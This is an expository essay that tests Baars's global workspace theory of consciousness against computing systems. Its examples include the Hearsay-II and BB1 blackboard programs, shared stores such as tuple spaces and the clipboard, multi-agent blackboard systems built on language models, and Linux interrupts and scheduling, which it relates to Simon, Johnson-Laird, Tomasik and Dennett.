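According to Baars, a true distributed system has "no central executive". The specialists select their own tasks, and nothing else assigns them problems or commands them to carry out a task. Baars cites the Hearsay work as an example of research on distributed systems, but Hearsay-II had a central scheduler.

His description is half right. Each knowledge source checked for itself whether it had anything to do, but it could then only propose an action, and the scheduler decided whether and when to run it.

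Whether the scheduler counts as an executive depends on how much information an executive needs. The scheduler compared descriptions that the knowledge sources supplied, and it could not control how they worked. It did much less than a manager does, but it still decided centrally which knowledge sources ran.

Baars's theory does allow for executives in the nervous system, which he says operate in a decentralised setting much as a government regulates a market economy. He compares consciousness instead to a broadcasting station, which a government may use but which does not govern. In his 1997 article, Baars compares the executive to a theatre director who works behind the scenes, apparently in the frontal cortex, and is not conscious. This separation of consciousness from the executive is closer to Hearsay-II, where the blackboard stored hypotheses and a separate component determined what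 to do about them.

In *Global Workspace Theory*, a 2005 interview with Ramsøy, Baars recalled that the speech program's processors could post their hypotheses and then "vote" on which was better. Erman and colleagues don't describe a vote. A single knowledge source calculated each hypothesis's credibility rating, and the others could influence a rating only indirectly, for instance by posting hypotheses that supported the one being rated.

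Baars's 1988 book describes something like a vote, but as part of his own model. He suggests that each specialist could add activation to a message or subtract it, so that a message fades from the workspace if its support drops too low or a rival becomes more popular. He illustrates cooperation between specialists with an imaginary conversation in which experts on vocabulary, syntax and meaning work out the run-together sounds of "I scream, you scream, we all scream for ice cream". At one point the syntax expert votes for the word "for". By 2005 he seems to have attributed this part of his model to Hearsay-II, the program that inspired it. Such a vote would determine which content stays in the workspace, whereas Hearsay-II's scheduler selected which action to run.

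### Where the limit on capacity comes from

Baars writes in *The Global Brainweb* that large computer architectures show typical "limited capacity" behaviour when information flows through a global workspace. He gives no example of such a computer and no reference for the claim. The works he cites immediately afterwards are his own, and he cites them for the role of consciousness in humans and other mammals. If true, the claim would be impressive support for the theory, because machines that engineers had built for their own purposes would have the same bottleneck as the mind.

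Hearsay-II does not support the claim, because it was short of processor time, not blackboard space. Baars himself remarks that a cheap calculator can store more numbers than a person can hold in immediate memory.

Baars's real argument for the limit, in his 1988 book, does not depend on computers. If a message in the workspace contradicts other specialists' messages, those specialists will compete with it and drive it out, so only a consistent message can stay. Messages that cannot be combined consistently must therefore take turns, which makes the workspace serial. Because the workspace has to exclude everything irrelevant or contradictory, its capacity is also far smaller than that of the specialists taken together. Baars also argues from the receiving side that the system is a single whole, so if all its parts must receive the same message, only one message can go out at a time.

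The argument from consistency explains why contradictory contents exclude each other, but not why compatible ones do. Someone who hears a different story in each ear can follow only one of them, even if the stories are about different people and don't contradict each other. The argument about the audience needs the further assumption that a receiver can deal with only one message at a time. A computer network can deliver many messages to every machine on it, and each machine can store them until it is ready. Baars admits that the limit of about seven items in short-term memory does not obviously follow from his framework. A shared store does not seem to create a bottleneck by itself, so an engineer who wants one has to build it in.

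### Why the audience has to respond

Conscious experiences tend to fade with repetition. A word repeated over and over seems to lose its meaning, and an image held still on the retina by a laboratory device disappears, at least for a while. Broadcast alone doesn't explain this, because a system could go on broadcasting the same thing for ever. Baars therefore adds a feedback loop. The specialists that receive a message send back signals for as long as they can still learn from it, and these signals help to keep it in the workspace. He calls them the "Nielsen ratings of the mind", after the ratings that measure the audiences of American television programmes. Once the receivers have adapted to the message, the signals stop and something more informative can take its place.

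Feedback also helps with what Baars calls the Threshold Paradox. A message needs the support of many specialists to get into the workspace, but it has to be in the workspace before it can reach them. One possible answer is a series of waiting rooms, workspaces of increasing reach in which a message can gather support as it goes. Another is that every candidate gets a momentary broadcast, too short for the person to report:

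1. The workspace broadcasts a message very briefly.
2. Some of the receivers ask for more of it.
3. The message stays longer and so recruits further support.
4. This continues until the message has lasted long enough for the person to report it.

Baars thinks this gradual growth is consistent with Benjamin Libet's finding that a touch on the skin can take up to half a second to become conscious, but he leaves open which answer is right. The process resembles ignition as Dehaene and Changeux later described it, because in both, the areas that receive a content help to sustain it.

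A hypothesis in Hearsay-II could stay on the blackboard even if no other program built on it. It could lose credibility as a result, but this affected only how much further work it received.

One objection to the feedback requirement is that some repeated experiences, such as chronic pain, one of Baars's own examples, never fade for good. Baars replies that a repeated signal can still be informative if the receivers interpret it in a new context. This is true of information as engineers define it, but it makes the claim hard to test. Unless researchers can show independently that the context has changed, the theory can explain any lasting experience after the fact.

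### Conditions beyond broadcast

Baars compares consciousness to a command on his Macintosh. He can press two buttons to search the whole computer for any document, by name or content, and he thinks consciousness creates a similar kind of access in a brain of 100 billion neurons. When people try to remember their mother's maiden name, the answer comes to them without any awareness of the search. The comparison works well for this kind of retrieval but less well for broadcast, because the documents on a Macintosh don't compete to be found and do nothing with the result. In the same passage, Baars cautions that human consciousness involves more than this, and a footnote lists five further conditions.

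Baars says that global access may be necessary for consciousness, but that nobody yet knows what would be sufficient. In his interview with Ramsøy, he pointed out that physicists have had good ideas about gravity for four centuries and still don't know its sufficient conditions. His list of conditions has changed a little. The 1988 book ends with five necessary conditions, including broadcast, and in the preface to the 2011 edition Baars complains that many discussions of his theory deal with only a fifth of it. The 1997 footnote gives five conditions in addition to global access. None of these five is a separate item on Butlin and colleagues' list, although one is similar to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's coherence requirement.

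That one is internal consistency, which means the contents of consciousness must not contradict each other at any given moment. A single phrase in Hearsay-II could meet this requirement because the grammar had to permit it, but the whole blackboard could not, since it held "Reddy" and "any" as rival interpretations of the same stretch of sound. Whether Hearsay-II was internally consistent therefore depends on whether its "content" is everything on the blackboard or only the hypothesis it was working on.

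The condition Hearsay-II meets best is that prior constraints outside consciousness must always shape what is conscious. People who read "tennis" before "set" understand "set" differently from people who read "tools" first, and they aren't aware of how this happens. In Hearsay-II, grammar rules limited which words could follow "are", but the rules were inside a knowledge source and never appeared on the blackboard as hypotheses.

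A conscious content must also be informative, meaning that the rest of the system must adapt to it. The program had something like this, since new hypotheses prompted other knowledge sources to act. But if it were given the same question a hundred times, it would presumably process it in much the same way each time, whereas in Baars's theory repetition eventually removes a content from consciousness.

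The requirement of minimum sensory involvement is harder to apply. Under this requirement, a conscious event may need to include sensations or mental images for some minimum time, which the 1988 book puts at between 50 and 250 milliseconds. Hypotheses in Hearsay-II lasted for the whole run, so they would last long enough. They came from measurements of sound, but whether those measurements count as sensory depends on what "sensory" means. If it just means that information comes from a sense organ or a microphone, the program meets the requirement. If it means that there is something it is like to have the sensation, nobody can apply the requirement without first deciding whether the program is conscious.

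Hearsay-II most clearly fails the last condition, access by a self-system. Baars uses "self-system" to mean a stable framework of goals and expectations that persists across situations and uses conscious information to act and to report. The closest thing in Hearsay-II was the pair of knowledge sources that set targets for the search, but those targets were used only to interpret the current sentence.

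## Shared stores: what they hold and what must compete to enter

The workspace is partly a store. In *Consciousness and the Brain* (2014), as quoted in Information Philosopher's *Stanislas Dehaene*, Dehaene describes consciousness as an evolved device for attending to a piece of information and keeping it active within a broadcasting system. Many computer programs also exchange information through a shared store. Useful points of comparison with the workspace are how much the store holds, what is allowed to write to it, what a new item displaces and how long an item lasts.

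### Scarce room and scarce processing time

A store is short of room when a new item can enter only if another one leaves. A computer is short of processing time when more work is waiting than it can do at once. Both shortages force a choice. If a full store drops an item, the rest of the system can no longer get it from there, but if a task has to wait for the processor, other programs can still read the information it would have used.

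Hearsay-II's scheduler had to choose between waiting activities because there were too few processors to run them all. Even a thousand times as much memory would not have changed that. With enough processors, the scheduler would have had nothing to choose, and the blackboard would still have held all the rival hypotheses. Extra processors would not remove the bottleneck in Baars's theory, because he derives it from the requirements that the message be consistent and that every receiver get the same one.

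The distinction is less clear in Baars's version with megaphones, which has no store. There the experts compete for time to speak, much as programs compete for time on a processor. But a turn with the megaphone puts one content before the whole audience, whereas a turn on a processor lets one program do some work. The theory requires that the chance for a content to reach everyone be scarce, whether the limit is on space or time.

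### Hearsay-II had room for the losers

Hearsay-II's blackboard kept rival hypotheses side by side until the end of the run, so adding a new one did not displace any others. According to Erman and colleagues, any knowledge source needed only a turn on the processor to add a hypothesis or change one that another source had added.

Keeping the losing hypotheses had advantages. Rival phrases could share parts, as when the program put "by", "about", "cite" and "not" in front of the same "Feigenbaum and Feldman". If the program revised its assessment of a shared part, the change passed to every larger hypothesis that contained it. A store that removed items with mediocre ratings might also have lost the correct word "any" before the program found where it belonged.

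Each run had a limited allowance of time and memory. If the program used up its allowance, it stopped and returned several of its best phrases, favouring long ones that overlapped as little as possible. Running out of memory therefore did not start a competition for the remaining places.

At one point, though, contents did compete to get onto the blackboard. The knowledge source that proposed words typically found about 50 candidates for each syllable position. It posted only some, chosen by their ratings and times, and kept the rest in an internal store. A stored candidate could still be posted later, because when the grammar predicted a word next to a phrase, the program looked for that word in the store before comparing it afresh with the sound.

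This is the closest Hearsay-II came to the theory's bottleneck for contents, but all the candidates came from a single knowledge source, which chose among its own proposals, whereas in the theory contents from different modules compete. The number of places was also one of the targets that the program could change when the search stalled. Erman and colleagues limited new hypotheses on the blackboard to save processing time, explaining that each one could set off more activity and the total could grow explosively.

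### Looking for a smaller workspace inside the program

Hearsay-II's global workspace could be only the highest-rated hypotheses on the blackboard, which would be like the bright spot on the stage of Baars's theatre. The rest of the blackboard would be more like memory.

One difficulty is that this group had no size limit. When several hypotheses had about the same rating, the scheduler usually worked on all of them, so the group grew whenever the evidence was ambiguous. The program also didn't always work on whatever had the highest rating. The phrase "are Reddy", rated 91, waited from step 12 to step 27 while the program extended several lower-rated phrases.

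The more serious difficulty is that a high rating did not make a hypothesis more available to knowledge sources, which could read a phrase rated 10 as easily as one rated 97.

The action now running is a better candidate, since it has won a competition and a single processor runs only one action at a time. It also has a content, which is the part of the problem it is working on. Cohen's *The control of reasoning under uncertainty* distinguishes focus of attention, or which part of a problem to work on, from control of inference, or how to work on it. Hearsay-II's scheduler made both choices at once, because each waiting action combined a knowledge source with the hypotheses that had triggered it. While the program was predicting which words could come before "and Feldman", that phrase was its focus of attention.

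Dehaene (2026) explains in his lectures that only one coalition of processors sends its outputs to the workspace at any moment. Similarly, only one knowledge source at a time wrote to the blackboard in Hearsay-II. However, everything earlier sources had written stayed on the blackboard, so all their results were available at once.

This reading does not meet the broadcast requirement. When the scheduler selected a phrase, only one knowledge source started to process it. The others could read the phrase, but they could already read it and its rivals before the selection. Dehaene and Naccache (2026) define conscious processing as the temporary selection of one piece of information together with its global broadcasting, so the same item has to be both selected and broadcast. In Hearsay-II, the scheduler did the selecting, while the blackboard made items available to every knowledge source with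 hardly any selection.

The limit of one action at a time was also due only to the hardware. In Fennell and Lesser's simulation, several actions ran at once, so if the running action were the workspace, adding processors would have added workspaces.

### BB1 put its plans on a second blackboard

Hearsay-II's developers set the scheduler's parameters by watching training runs and did not adjust them during tests. Barbara Hayes-Roth, a computer scientist at Stanford, wanted programs to be able to change their own priorities as they worked. Her 1985 architecture, BB1, has two blackboards, each with its own knowledge sources. The domain blackboard holds the developing solution to the problem, and the control blackboard holds a plan for what the program should work on.

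Johnson and Hayes-Roth (1987), in *Integrating Diverse Reasoning Methods in the BB1 Blackboard Control Architecture*, describe a repeating cycle:

1. BB1 runs the chosen action, which changes one of the blackboards. A change to the control blackboard can alter how BB1 rates actions in the next step.
2. It adds any newly triggered actions to the list and rates every action on the list against the current plan.
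3. It chooses the action with the highest rating among those that can run.

PROTEAN, a program that uses BB1 to work out the three-dimensional shape of proteins, illustrates this. It "anchors" a piece of the protein by calculating where it could lie relative to a reference piece. It "yokes" two anchored pieces by using the constraints between them to narrow down both positions. The plan contains instructions called foci, each favouring a certain kind of action.

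At cycle 27 of one run, the action with the highest rating was to yoke helices 2 and 3, but it could not run because the program had not yet anchored helix 3. BB1 took the best action that could run, which was to anchor helix 2. This left an unmanageably large number of possible positions for helix 2, and over the next two cycles two control knowledge sources added foci to the plan. One favoured narrowing those positions, and the other favoured anything that would get helix 3 anchored.

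At cycle 30 the scheduler rated the waiting actions against all five active foci and chose to anchor helix 3. BB1 then removed the focus that had prescribed this action. Next it narrowed the positions of helix 2 and removed the focus for that step too. At cycle 34 it finally yoked helices 2 and 3.

This is much of what state-dependent attention involves. One result changed what the program did next, and when it couldn't do a task because a requirement was unmet, it switched to a different task and later returned to the first. Cohen uses medical diagnosis to describe the balance such a system must strike. A doctor whose focus of attention is too hard to change may fixate on the wrong disease, and one whose focus changes constantly will never reach a diagnosis. BB1 dealt with this by keeping each focus until the program had achieved its objective.

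But Butlin and colleagues' condition concerns attention that depends on a limited workspace, which BB1 didn't have. Five foci could be active at once, alongside broader strategies, and adding another did not push any of them out. BB1 removed a focus because it had finished with it. It could call on one specialist after another as the problem required, without a bottleneck for contents.

The example also shows only part of what BB1 was designed to do. Johnson and Hayes-Roth describe two ways for the program to reason backwards from a goal. In the PROTEAN run, it started from a highly rated action that could not yet run. The other way was to start from an important focus that no available action could serve, and work out which knowledge sources might help. They had not implemented this second way by 1987, though it is closer to planning a dinner party, which also begins with a goal. They acknowledge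 that Hearsay-II had combined similar methods of reasoning, but claim that BB1 uses one general mechanism where Hearsay-II had each method engineered separately.

### Tuple spaces, shared memory and the clipboard

Ordinary software has simpler shared stores, which differ a good deal in their rules:

| Store | How much it holds | Who may write | What a new item displaces | How long an item lasts |
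|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuple space | As much as memory allows | Any process with access | Nothing | Until a process removes it |
| Shared memory | A region of fixed size | Any program with permission | Whatever was at the same address | Until a program overwrites it or the system frees the region |
| Clipboard | Usually one item | Usually the user, through a program | The previous item | Until the next copy, or until something clears it |

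The tuple space comes from Linda, which David Gelernter developed in the 1980s to coordinate parallel programs. A tuple is a short ordered list of values, such as "temperature, kitchen, 21". A process adds a tuple to the space with the operation *out*. To get one, it supplies a pattern, such as "temperature, kitchen" followed by any number. The operation *rd* copies a matching tuple, and *in* also removes the original from the space. If nothing matches, the process waits.

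If several tuples match, Linda returns one of them, and the programmer cannot rely on its being any particular one. Linda does not select the tuple by how important or well supported it is. In a common use of Linda, one process puts out a batch of tasks and a group of identical workers take them with *in*. Once a worker has taken a task, no other worker can see it. The receivers therefore compete for contents, whereas in global workspace theory the contents compete and the winner reaches the whole audience.

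Programs that share memory can all read and write the same region. The region is global in the bare sense that Baars borrowed from programming, and it can be very small. A shared variable may have room for only one number, so if two programs write to it, the later value replaces the earlier one, even if the earlier one signalled a fire and the later one is a routine reading. Programmers usually regard unplanned overwriting like this as a bug and use locks to prevent it. A store can therefore be tiny, and its contents can constantly replace each other, without any mechanism choosing between them on their merits.

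Contents compete for room in a cache, a small, fast memory that holds copies of data from a larger, slower one. When the cache is full, a rule determines what to discard, often the item that has gone unused longest, so the computer's recent activity affects what stays. But a cache only makes data quicker to reach, and a program should calculate the same result without it. In global workspace theory, by contrast, a content that fails to enter the workspace is unavailable to most of the system.

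The clipboard usually holds one item, and almost any program can use it. Hearsay-II lacked this combination. The clipboard also partly solves the problem that Dehaene sees in current machines, where one program holds information that the others don't use. For example, someone can copy a figure from a spreadsheet into an email even if the two programs have nothing else in common.

The user selects what goes on the clipboard. Programs don't offer rival contents from which the clipboard takes the strongest. They can write to it themselves, as a password manager does when it puts a password there and clears it a little later, but the latest item just replaces the one before. The clipboard history in Windows keeps up to 25 items and, when full, drops the oldest one the user has not pinned, so it stores more without being selective.

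The user also decides where the clipboard's contents go. In the passage from his 2014 book, Dehaene writes that people can send conscious information flexibly to other areas according to their current goals, and can name it, evaluate it, memorise it or plan with it. Nothing like this happens to a sentence on the clipboard until somebody pastes it. Counting the user as part of the system would tell us nothing about the clipboard, because the system's goals and its way of choosing what to copy would come from the conscious person we had added.

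How long an item lasts is a poor test for computers. Dehaene and Naccache (2001) list keeping information for an extended period among the mental tasks that require consciousness. This is hard for people, who soon forget a phone number if they stop rehearsing it, but a computer's clipboard can hold the number all afternoon without any program working to maintain it.

### Blackboards for teams of language models

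In 2025 researchers returned to blackboards as a way to coordinate several agents, here meaning language models that have particular roles and can take actions such as running code. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so we might expect these systems to be short of room.

Salemi, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science*, built a system to answer questions about data without being told which files contain the answer. One of their collections has 1,556 files, too many for one context window, so the system divides the files among helper agents, which analyze them in advance. Another helper searches the web. The main agent posts requests on the blackboard without addressing them to any particular helper, and each helper assesses whether it can contribute. Replies go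 to a separate board that only the main agent reads, so that the helpers do not influence each other.

The reason for this design resembles Baars's argument for broadcasting: the main agent doesn't need to know in advance which specialist can help. Salemi and colleagues compared it with a version in which the main agent calls on helpers by name. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the language model, the blackboard version averaged 28.5 percent on three sets of test questions, and the other version averaged 24.0 percent. Across four language models, the relative improvement over the best alternative ranged from 13 to 57 percent. The 57 percent improvement came from the weakest model, whose score rose from 5.0 to 7.9 percent. The blackboard version took about as long as the version that calls helpers by name but cost 1.8 times as much per question.

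The design as described doesn't limit how much either board can hold. The main agent can take at most ten actions per question, which limits processing rather than storage, though it also keeps the number of requests small. Requests don't compete because only the main agent writes them. Replies don't have to compete either, because the main agent receives all of them and can use or ignore each one. In one example, three of the eight helpers replied, and together they identified every file the question required. A bottleneck that admitted only one reply could have lost part of the answer.

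The context window is a store with limited room, but the design divides up the files beforehand, so their contents never have to compete for space in one window. State-dependent attention is easier to find, because the main agent bases each action on the results of earlier ones, so one helper's reply can lead to a request that another helper answers.

In Han and Zhang's (2025) *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, all the agents write on a common board. For each question, the system generates several experts and adds five standing roles: a planner, a critic, a decider, a conflict-resolver and a cleaner. The control unit, a language model, reads the board and chooses which agents act next. Each chosen agent receives the entire public board as part of its prompt and adds its own message. The process ends when the decider gives an answer, or after four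 rounds.

Using two language models from 2024, the system averaged 81.7 percent on six sets of test questions, compared with 80.6 percent for the best of the other fixed multi-agent designs. But when Han and Zhang used only Llama, the weaker of the two models at mathematics, the system scored 58.4 percent on one set of mathematical problems, while a single copy of Llama reasoning step by step scored 62.2 percent.

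Removing the control unit and letting each agent decide for itself whether to respond changed scores by about half a percentage point or less, but the system processed roughly three to four and a half times as much text. The control unit therefore mainly saved processing, whereas in Hearsay-II, choosing what to run next improved both accuracy and speed.

The cleaner comes closer to limiting what the board holds, because it deletes messages it judges useless or redundant. When Han and Zhang had it mark these messages instead of deleting them, scores fell on all three question sets they tried, by 0.8, 0.5 and 1.6 percentage points. They conclude that managing the board's contents is necessary, but the evidence is thin. The 0.5-point fall, on a set of 198 difficult science questions, amounts to one question.

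Deletion also differs from competition for places. The cleaner removes a message because of what is wrong with it, and would do so even if the board were nearly empty. Twenty useful messages could all stay, because Han and Zhang set no maximum. Still, every agent that acts after a message is posted has to process it, so a long board uses up processing time, just as extra hypotheses did in Hearsay-II.

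The conflict-resolver comes closer to Baars's rule that contradictory messages cannot remain in the workspace together. It looks for messages that contradict each other and identifies the agents that wrote them. Those agents then discuss the contradiction in a private part of the blackboard and post new messages on the public part, but the new messages may still contradict each other. All the agents reached the same answer on 89.8 percent of the general knowledge questions, but on only 29.4 percent of the mathematical problems. When the agents disagree, the system can ask each for an answer and choose the one most similar to the rest.

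## Operating systems: interrupts, schedulers and the comparison with attention

Most shared stores do not make their contents compete for entry, but an operating system constantly has to settle competition for the processor, because many programs and devices need it and only a few can use it at once. It also has to respond to events that nobody can schedule, such as a key press or data arriving from a network. Since the 1960s, psychologists and philosophers have compared both jobs with attention, and some have compared the operating system with consciousness.

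### From a key press to a letter on the screen

Suppose someone is typing on a Linux laptop that is also converting a video. The processor is working on the video when the person presses a key. This is what happens next:

1. The keyboard's controller detects the key press and sends the processor an interrupt, a signal to suspend its current work.
2. The processor finishes the instruction it is executing and saves its place in the video program, along with a few other values it needs in order to resume.
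3. Every source of interrupts has a number. The processor looks up this number in a table, which gives the location of a handler, a short piece of code in the operating system.
4. The handler reads a code for the key from the controller, stores it in memory and finishes, usually within microseconds.
5. The operating system leaves any slower work until a little later, when other interrupts can get through again. This deferred work passes the key code on and marks the program that is waiting for it as ready to run.
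6. The scheduler decides when that program runs.

On a desktop system, the waiting program is usually a display server, which manages the screen. It passes the key press to the window the user has selected, which wakes the word processor. The video program later continues from the instruction it had reached, with its data intact.

Programmers call a running program a process. *Process Scheduling*, a textbook chapter on Linux, explains that a process can sleep until, for example, someone types, network data arrives or a set time passes. A computer may therefore have many processes in memory and only one that is ready to run. A video program, by contrast, always has more to do. A clock interrupts the processor at regular intervals, often every millisecond, so the scheduler can take the processor away from a program that would otherwise keep it.

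An interrupt can arrive when the operating system is, for example, halfway through updating a list, and a handler that uses the same list could then find it in an inconsistent state. The processor can therefore mask interrupts, or hold them back for a short time. A masked request normally stays pending until the mask is removed, though two requests from the same device may merge into one. A few signals, such as reports of serious hardware faults, cannot be masked. When several requests are pending, the interrupt controller orders them by priority, and on some systems an urgent interrupt can suspend the handler of a less urgent one.

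### How Linux divides the processor

Each Linux process has a "nice" value between −20 and 19, normally 0. A process with a higher value is nicer in the sense that it leaves more time for the others. The scheduler converts the value into a weight and gives each busy process a share of the processor in proportion:

share = the process's weight ÷ the total weight of all processes that are ready to run

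Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau (2020), in *Scheduling*, print the full list of weights. A process at nice 0 has a weight of 1,024, and one at nice 5 has a weight of 335. If the two compete for a single processor, the first gets 1,024 ÷ 1,359 of the time, or about 75 percent, and the second gets about 25 percent. The same formula gives these results when a process at nice 0 competes with one other:

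| Nice value of the other process | Its weight | Its share | Share left for the process at nice 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,024 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 820 | 44.5% | 55.5% |
| 5 | 335 | 24.7% | 75.3% |
| 10 | 110 | 9.7% | 90.3% |
| 19 | 15 | 1.4% | 98.6% |

The shares depend on what else is running. If a second process at nice 0 joins the pair at nice 0 and nice 5, the two at nice 0 get about 43 percent each and the one at nice 5 gets about 14 percent. If the process at nice 5 is the only one ready to run, it gets the whole processor.

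Each step down the list divides the weight by roughly 1.25. Poli (2019), in *Question about sched_prio_to_weight values*, asked the kernel's developers why some of the numbers differ slightly from that formula, but the differences are too small to matter here. Because the steps are multiplicative, two processes divide the time according only to the difference between their nice values. A process at −5 and one at 0 also split it about 75 to 25. According to Linux kernel documentation, under an older scheduler the effect of one step could depend on the starting level.

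To keep to these shares, the scheduler gives each process a clock that runs faster if the process has a lower weight. At nice 0 the clock advances by one millisecond for every millisecond the process runs, and at nice 5 it advances by about three. For many years Linux used the Completely Fair Scheduler, which always ran the process whose clock was furthest behind.

Linux began replacing its Completely Fair Scheduler with "earliest eligible virtual deadline first" (EEVDF) in version 6.6, although Kim's (2026) lecture slides on operating systems date the new scheduler from 6.12. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *EEVDF Scheduler*, the scheduler first calculates each process's lag, which is positive if the process has had less than its fair share of time and negative if it has had more. Only processes with a lag of zero or above are eligible. The scheduler gives each of these a virtual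 deadline and runs the one whose deadline comes first. Lecture slides from Virginia Tech define the deadline as the reading on the process's clock plus the amount of clock time the process has requested.

Suppose the word processor and the video program have equal weights, and both clocks read 100 milliseconds. The word processor requests turns of 3 milliseconds and the video program requests turns of 12. Their deadlines are 103 and 112, so the word processor goes first. It has then had more than its share, so it becomes ineligible and the video program runs. The word processor's shorter request gets it a turn sooner but doesn't give it more time overall.

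Schedulers have to treat sleeping processes differently. A word processor that has waited ten minutes for a key has used almost no processor time, so its clock would be far behind the others. According to slides from Hobart and William Smith Colleges (2026), it could then have monopolised the processor under the older scheduler, which prevented this by moving its clock forward to the lowest reading among the processes that were ready. The new rule must also stop a process that has overrun its share from erasing the excess by sleeping briefly. Linux instead lets the excess fade gradually.

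### Simon on interruption and emotion

In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967), Herbert Simon used the same mechanisms to explain human behavior. He was answering the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had objected that computer models of thinking had no emotions and pursued only one goal at a time. In his theory, the human nervous system is basically a serial processor. Within about a tenth of a second, its processes can affect only a few items in memory, perhaps seven.

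One of Simon's reasons is that people can attend to only a few things at once. The other is that parts of a system working in parallel need coordination if they depend on each other's results, because each needs some way to check how recent the other's results are. The more they interact, the more coordination they need, and Simon argues that the coordinating system will itself be serial.

A serial processor with many needs has to divide its time among them. It can put goals in a queue, so that a person who gets hungry while working eats after finishing the work, or it can follow a fixed cycle with a period for each goal. Operating systems use both methods. Neither is good enough when a delay could be fatal, so Simon adds an interrupt system, in which a program runs almost continuously to detect urgent events and can interrupt whatever the person is doing.

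Simon identifies emotion closely with the interrupt mechanism. Three kinds of event can trigger it: signs of danger in the surroundings, bodily needs such as hunger, and alarming associations in memory. The interruption replaces the current goals with new ones, and it may also arouse the body and produce feelings. With practice, people need fewer interruptions and show fewer signs of emotion. For example, an unskilled cyclist has to keep breaking off a conversation to attend to the road, while a skilled one can do both.

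Interruption can go wrong in similar ways in people and computers. Simon notes that if an intense stimulus persists, it may keep interrupting a person's response to it, so that they never manage an organised reaction. A computer on a busy network can spend so much time handling interrupts that no program gets to process the data. Linux deals with this by masking the network device's interrupts and collecting data from it at intervals until traffic eases.

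Simon's noticing program does more than a keyboard controller. It has to recognise that an event matters, and Simon says that people are more likely to notice stimuli that are intense and unexpected. The controller detects only that a key has moved. Simon's interruption also changes what the person is trying to do, whereas an interrupt handler runs for a few microseconds and usually leaves every program's task unchanged. The nearest equivalent in a computer would be the whole sequence in which an event wakes a program and the scheduler runs it in place of another.

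Simon says little about consciousness. He mentions feelings of emotion, suggests they come from bodily arousal, and then largely leaves them aside. His paper supports an analogy between interrupts and the control of attention, but gives no reason to think that an interrupted machine feels anything.

Sloman and Croucher (1981) took the idea further in *Why robots will have emotions*, arguing that fulfilling or violating one motive can disturb the processes that other motives have started, so understanding emotion requires studying the whole architecture of a mind. In a 1990 online discussion, Sloman confirmed they had argued that emotions may emerge from what a system needs to do to survive in the real world. *Analysis of a model of emotions* lists Sloman and Croucher among theorists who think that a machine with needs to satisfy, many obstacles, and limited power and knowledge would have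 to be emotional to survive.

Beaudoin and Sloman (1991), in *A Proposal for a Study of Motive Processing*, describe a mechanism that resembles interrupt priority and masking. A new motive can divert attention only if its "insistence" exceeds the adjustable threshold of a filter. A surgeon might have a high threshold during an operation, so that a fire alarm diverts attention but a wish for coffee doesn't. This mechanism is closer to global workspace theory than a computer's interrupts are, because motives have content. The filter admits or blocks a demand to do something about the fire, whereas an interrupt controller compares the priorities of numbered sources.

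### Consciousness as an operating system

The psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird proposed in 1983 that the conscious part of the mind resembles an operating system. Scaruffi (2000), in *Philip Johnson-Laird*, summarises the idea as a hierarchy of processors, with serial conscious thought in the operating system at the top and parallel unconscious processing below it.

*Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions* (Oatley and Johnson-Laird, 1987) explains why a mind might need such a hierarchy. In their account, the mind consists of modules, each of which starts when it receives the right input and tries to finish its own task. Two modules could get stuck if each were waiting for the other's output. One solution is for higher processors to call lower ones in an appropriate order, with a processor "corresponding to an operating system" at the top. The top processor needs some model of the whole system,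 including itself, though Oatley and Johnson-Laird acknowledge that nobody has yet worked out what that implies.

Johnson-Laird identifies consciousness with the processor in charge, but Baars separates consciousness from the executive. So even if an ordinary operating system were very like the one Johnson-Laird describes, that would not make it a workspace in Baars's sense.

An operating system only partly resembles the top-level processor in Oatley and Johnson-Laird's account. It has a model of the whole computer in a thin sense, because it keeps records of every process, every device and the use of memory. But their top-level processor constructs plans by searching, inferring and evaluating, which makes conscious planning slow and error-prone. On a laptop, applications do that kind of work. A chess program evaluates moves and a route planner compares roads, while the operating system does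 routine work quickly and reliably. If planning is the mark of consciousness, the comparison suggests looking for it in the applications rather than in the operating system.

### Attention on a laptop

Tomasik (2014) applies the comparison to computers and argues that an ordinary laptop deserves to be called "marginally sentient". The argument relies on many small similarities. A laptop has inputs and outputs, short-term and long-term memory, programs with goals, and ways of monitoring its own performance. Tomasik thinks a 1995 operating system is closer to a brain than a 2015 image classifier is, because it combines more of the components that a mind needs.

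Tomasik treats the computing time an operating system allocates as its attention. Keyboard interrupts influence it from the bottom up, and process priorities influence it from the top down. Tomasik adds that people, like a processor, can't really multitask, at least with their full conscious attention, and have to switch between tasks.

Tomasik also draws on the neuroscientist Michael Graziano's attention schema theory, which holds that awareness is the brain's simplified model of its own attention. The Windows program Task Manager shows how much processor time and memory each process is using, but leaves out nearly all the details of how Windows allocates them. A user can also change a process's priority through it. Tomasik calls this a very crude attention schema, but does not claim that a laptop loses whatever sentience it has when Task Manager is closed. Task Manager is one of many examples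 of a simple operation that resembles something in a conscious mind.

An argument from many partial similarities suits Tomasik's view that sentience comes in degrees. It works less well for global workspace theory, which requires the parts to be connected in a particular way. A system with separate mechanisms for selection, memory and communication could resemble a brain in many ways and still never broadcast the content it selected.

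### A question for Dennett

In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett describes the conscious mind as a serial virtual machine that runs on the brain's parallel hardware. A virtual machine is software that makes one kind of computer behave like another. Dennett calls this one "von Neumannesque" after John von Neumann, namesake of the standard computer design in which a processor executes one instruction after another.

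Tomasik quotes the philosopher Tadeusz Zawidzki, who raises the question of why desktop computers, which are real von Neumann machines, are not conscious if consciousness is a simulation of such a machine. According to Zawidzki, Dennett replies that brains need to do more self-reflection than computers do. Tomasik answers that self-reflection is a matter of degree, so laptops might have a little consciousness.

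In his reply, Dennett concedes that serial processing is not enough for consciousness. He argues that consciousness depends on what the serial machine does, and in particular on how it monitors itself. In an earlier paper, he distinguishes several kinds of access, which helps to show what Task Manager lacks. One part of a program has computational access to information if it can use that information. People outside the program have public access if, for instance, the program prints a record of its steps. Both differ from the access a person has to the contents of consciousness. Task Manager mainly gives the user public access. The user reads the display and decides which process to stop, so much of the self-reflection takes place in the person.

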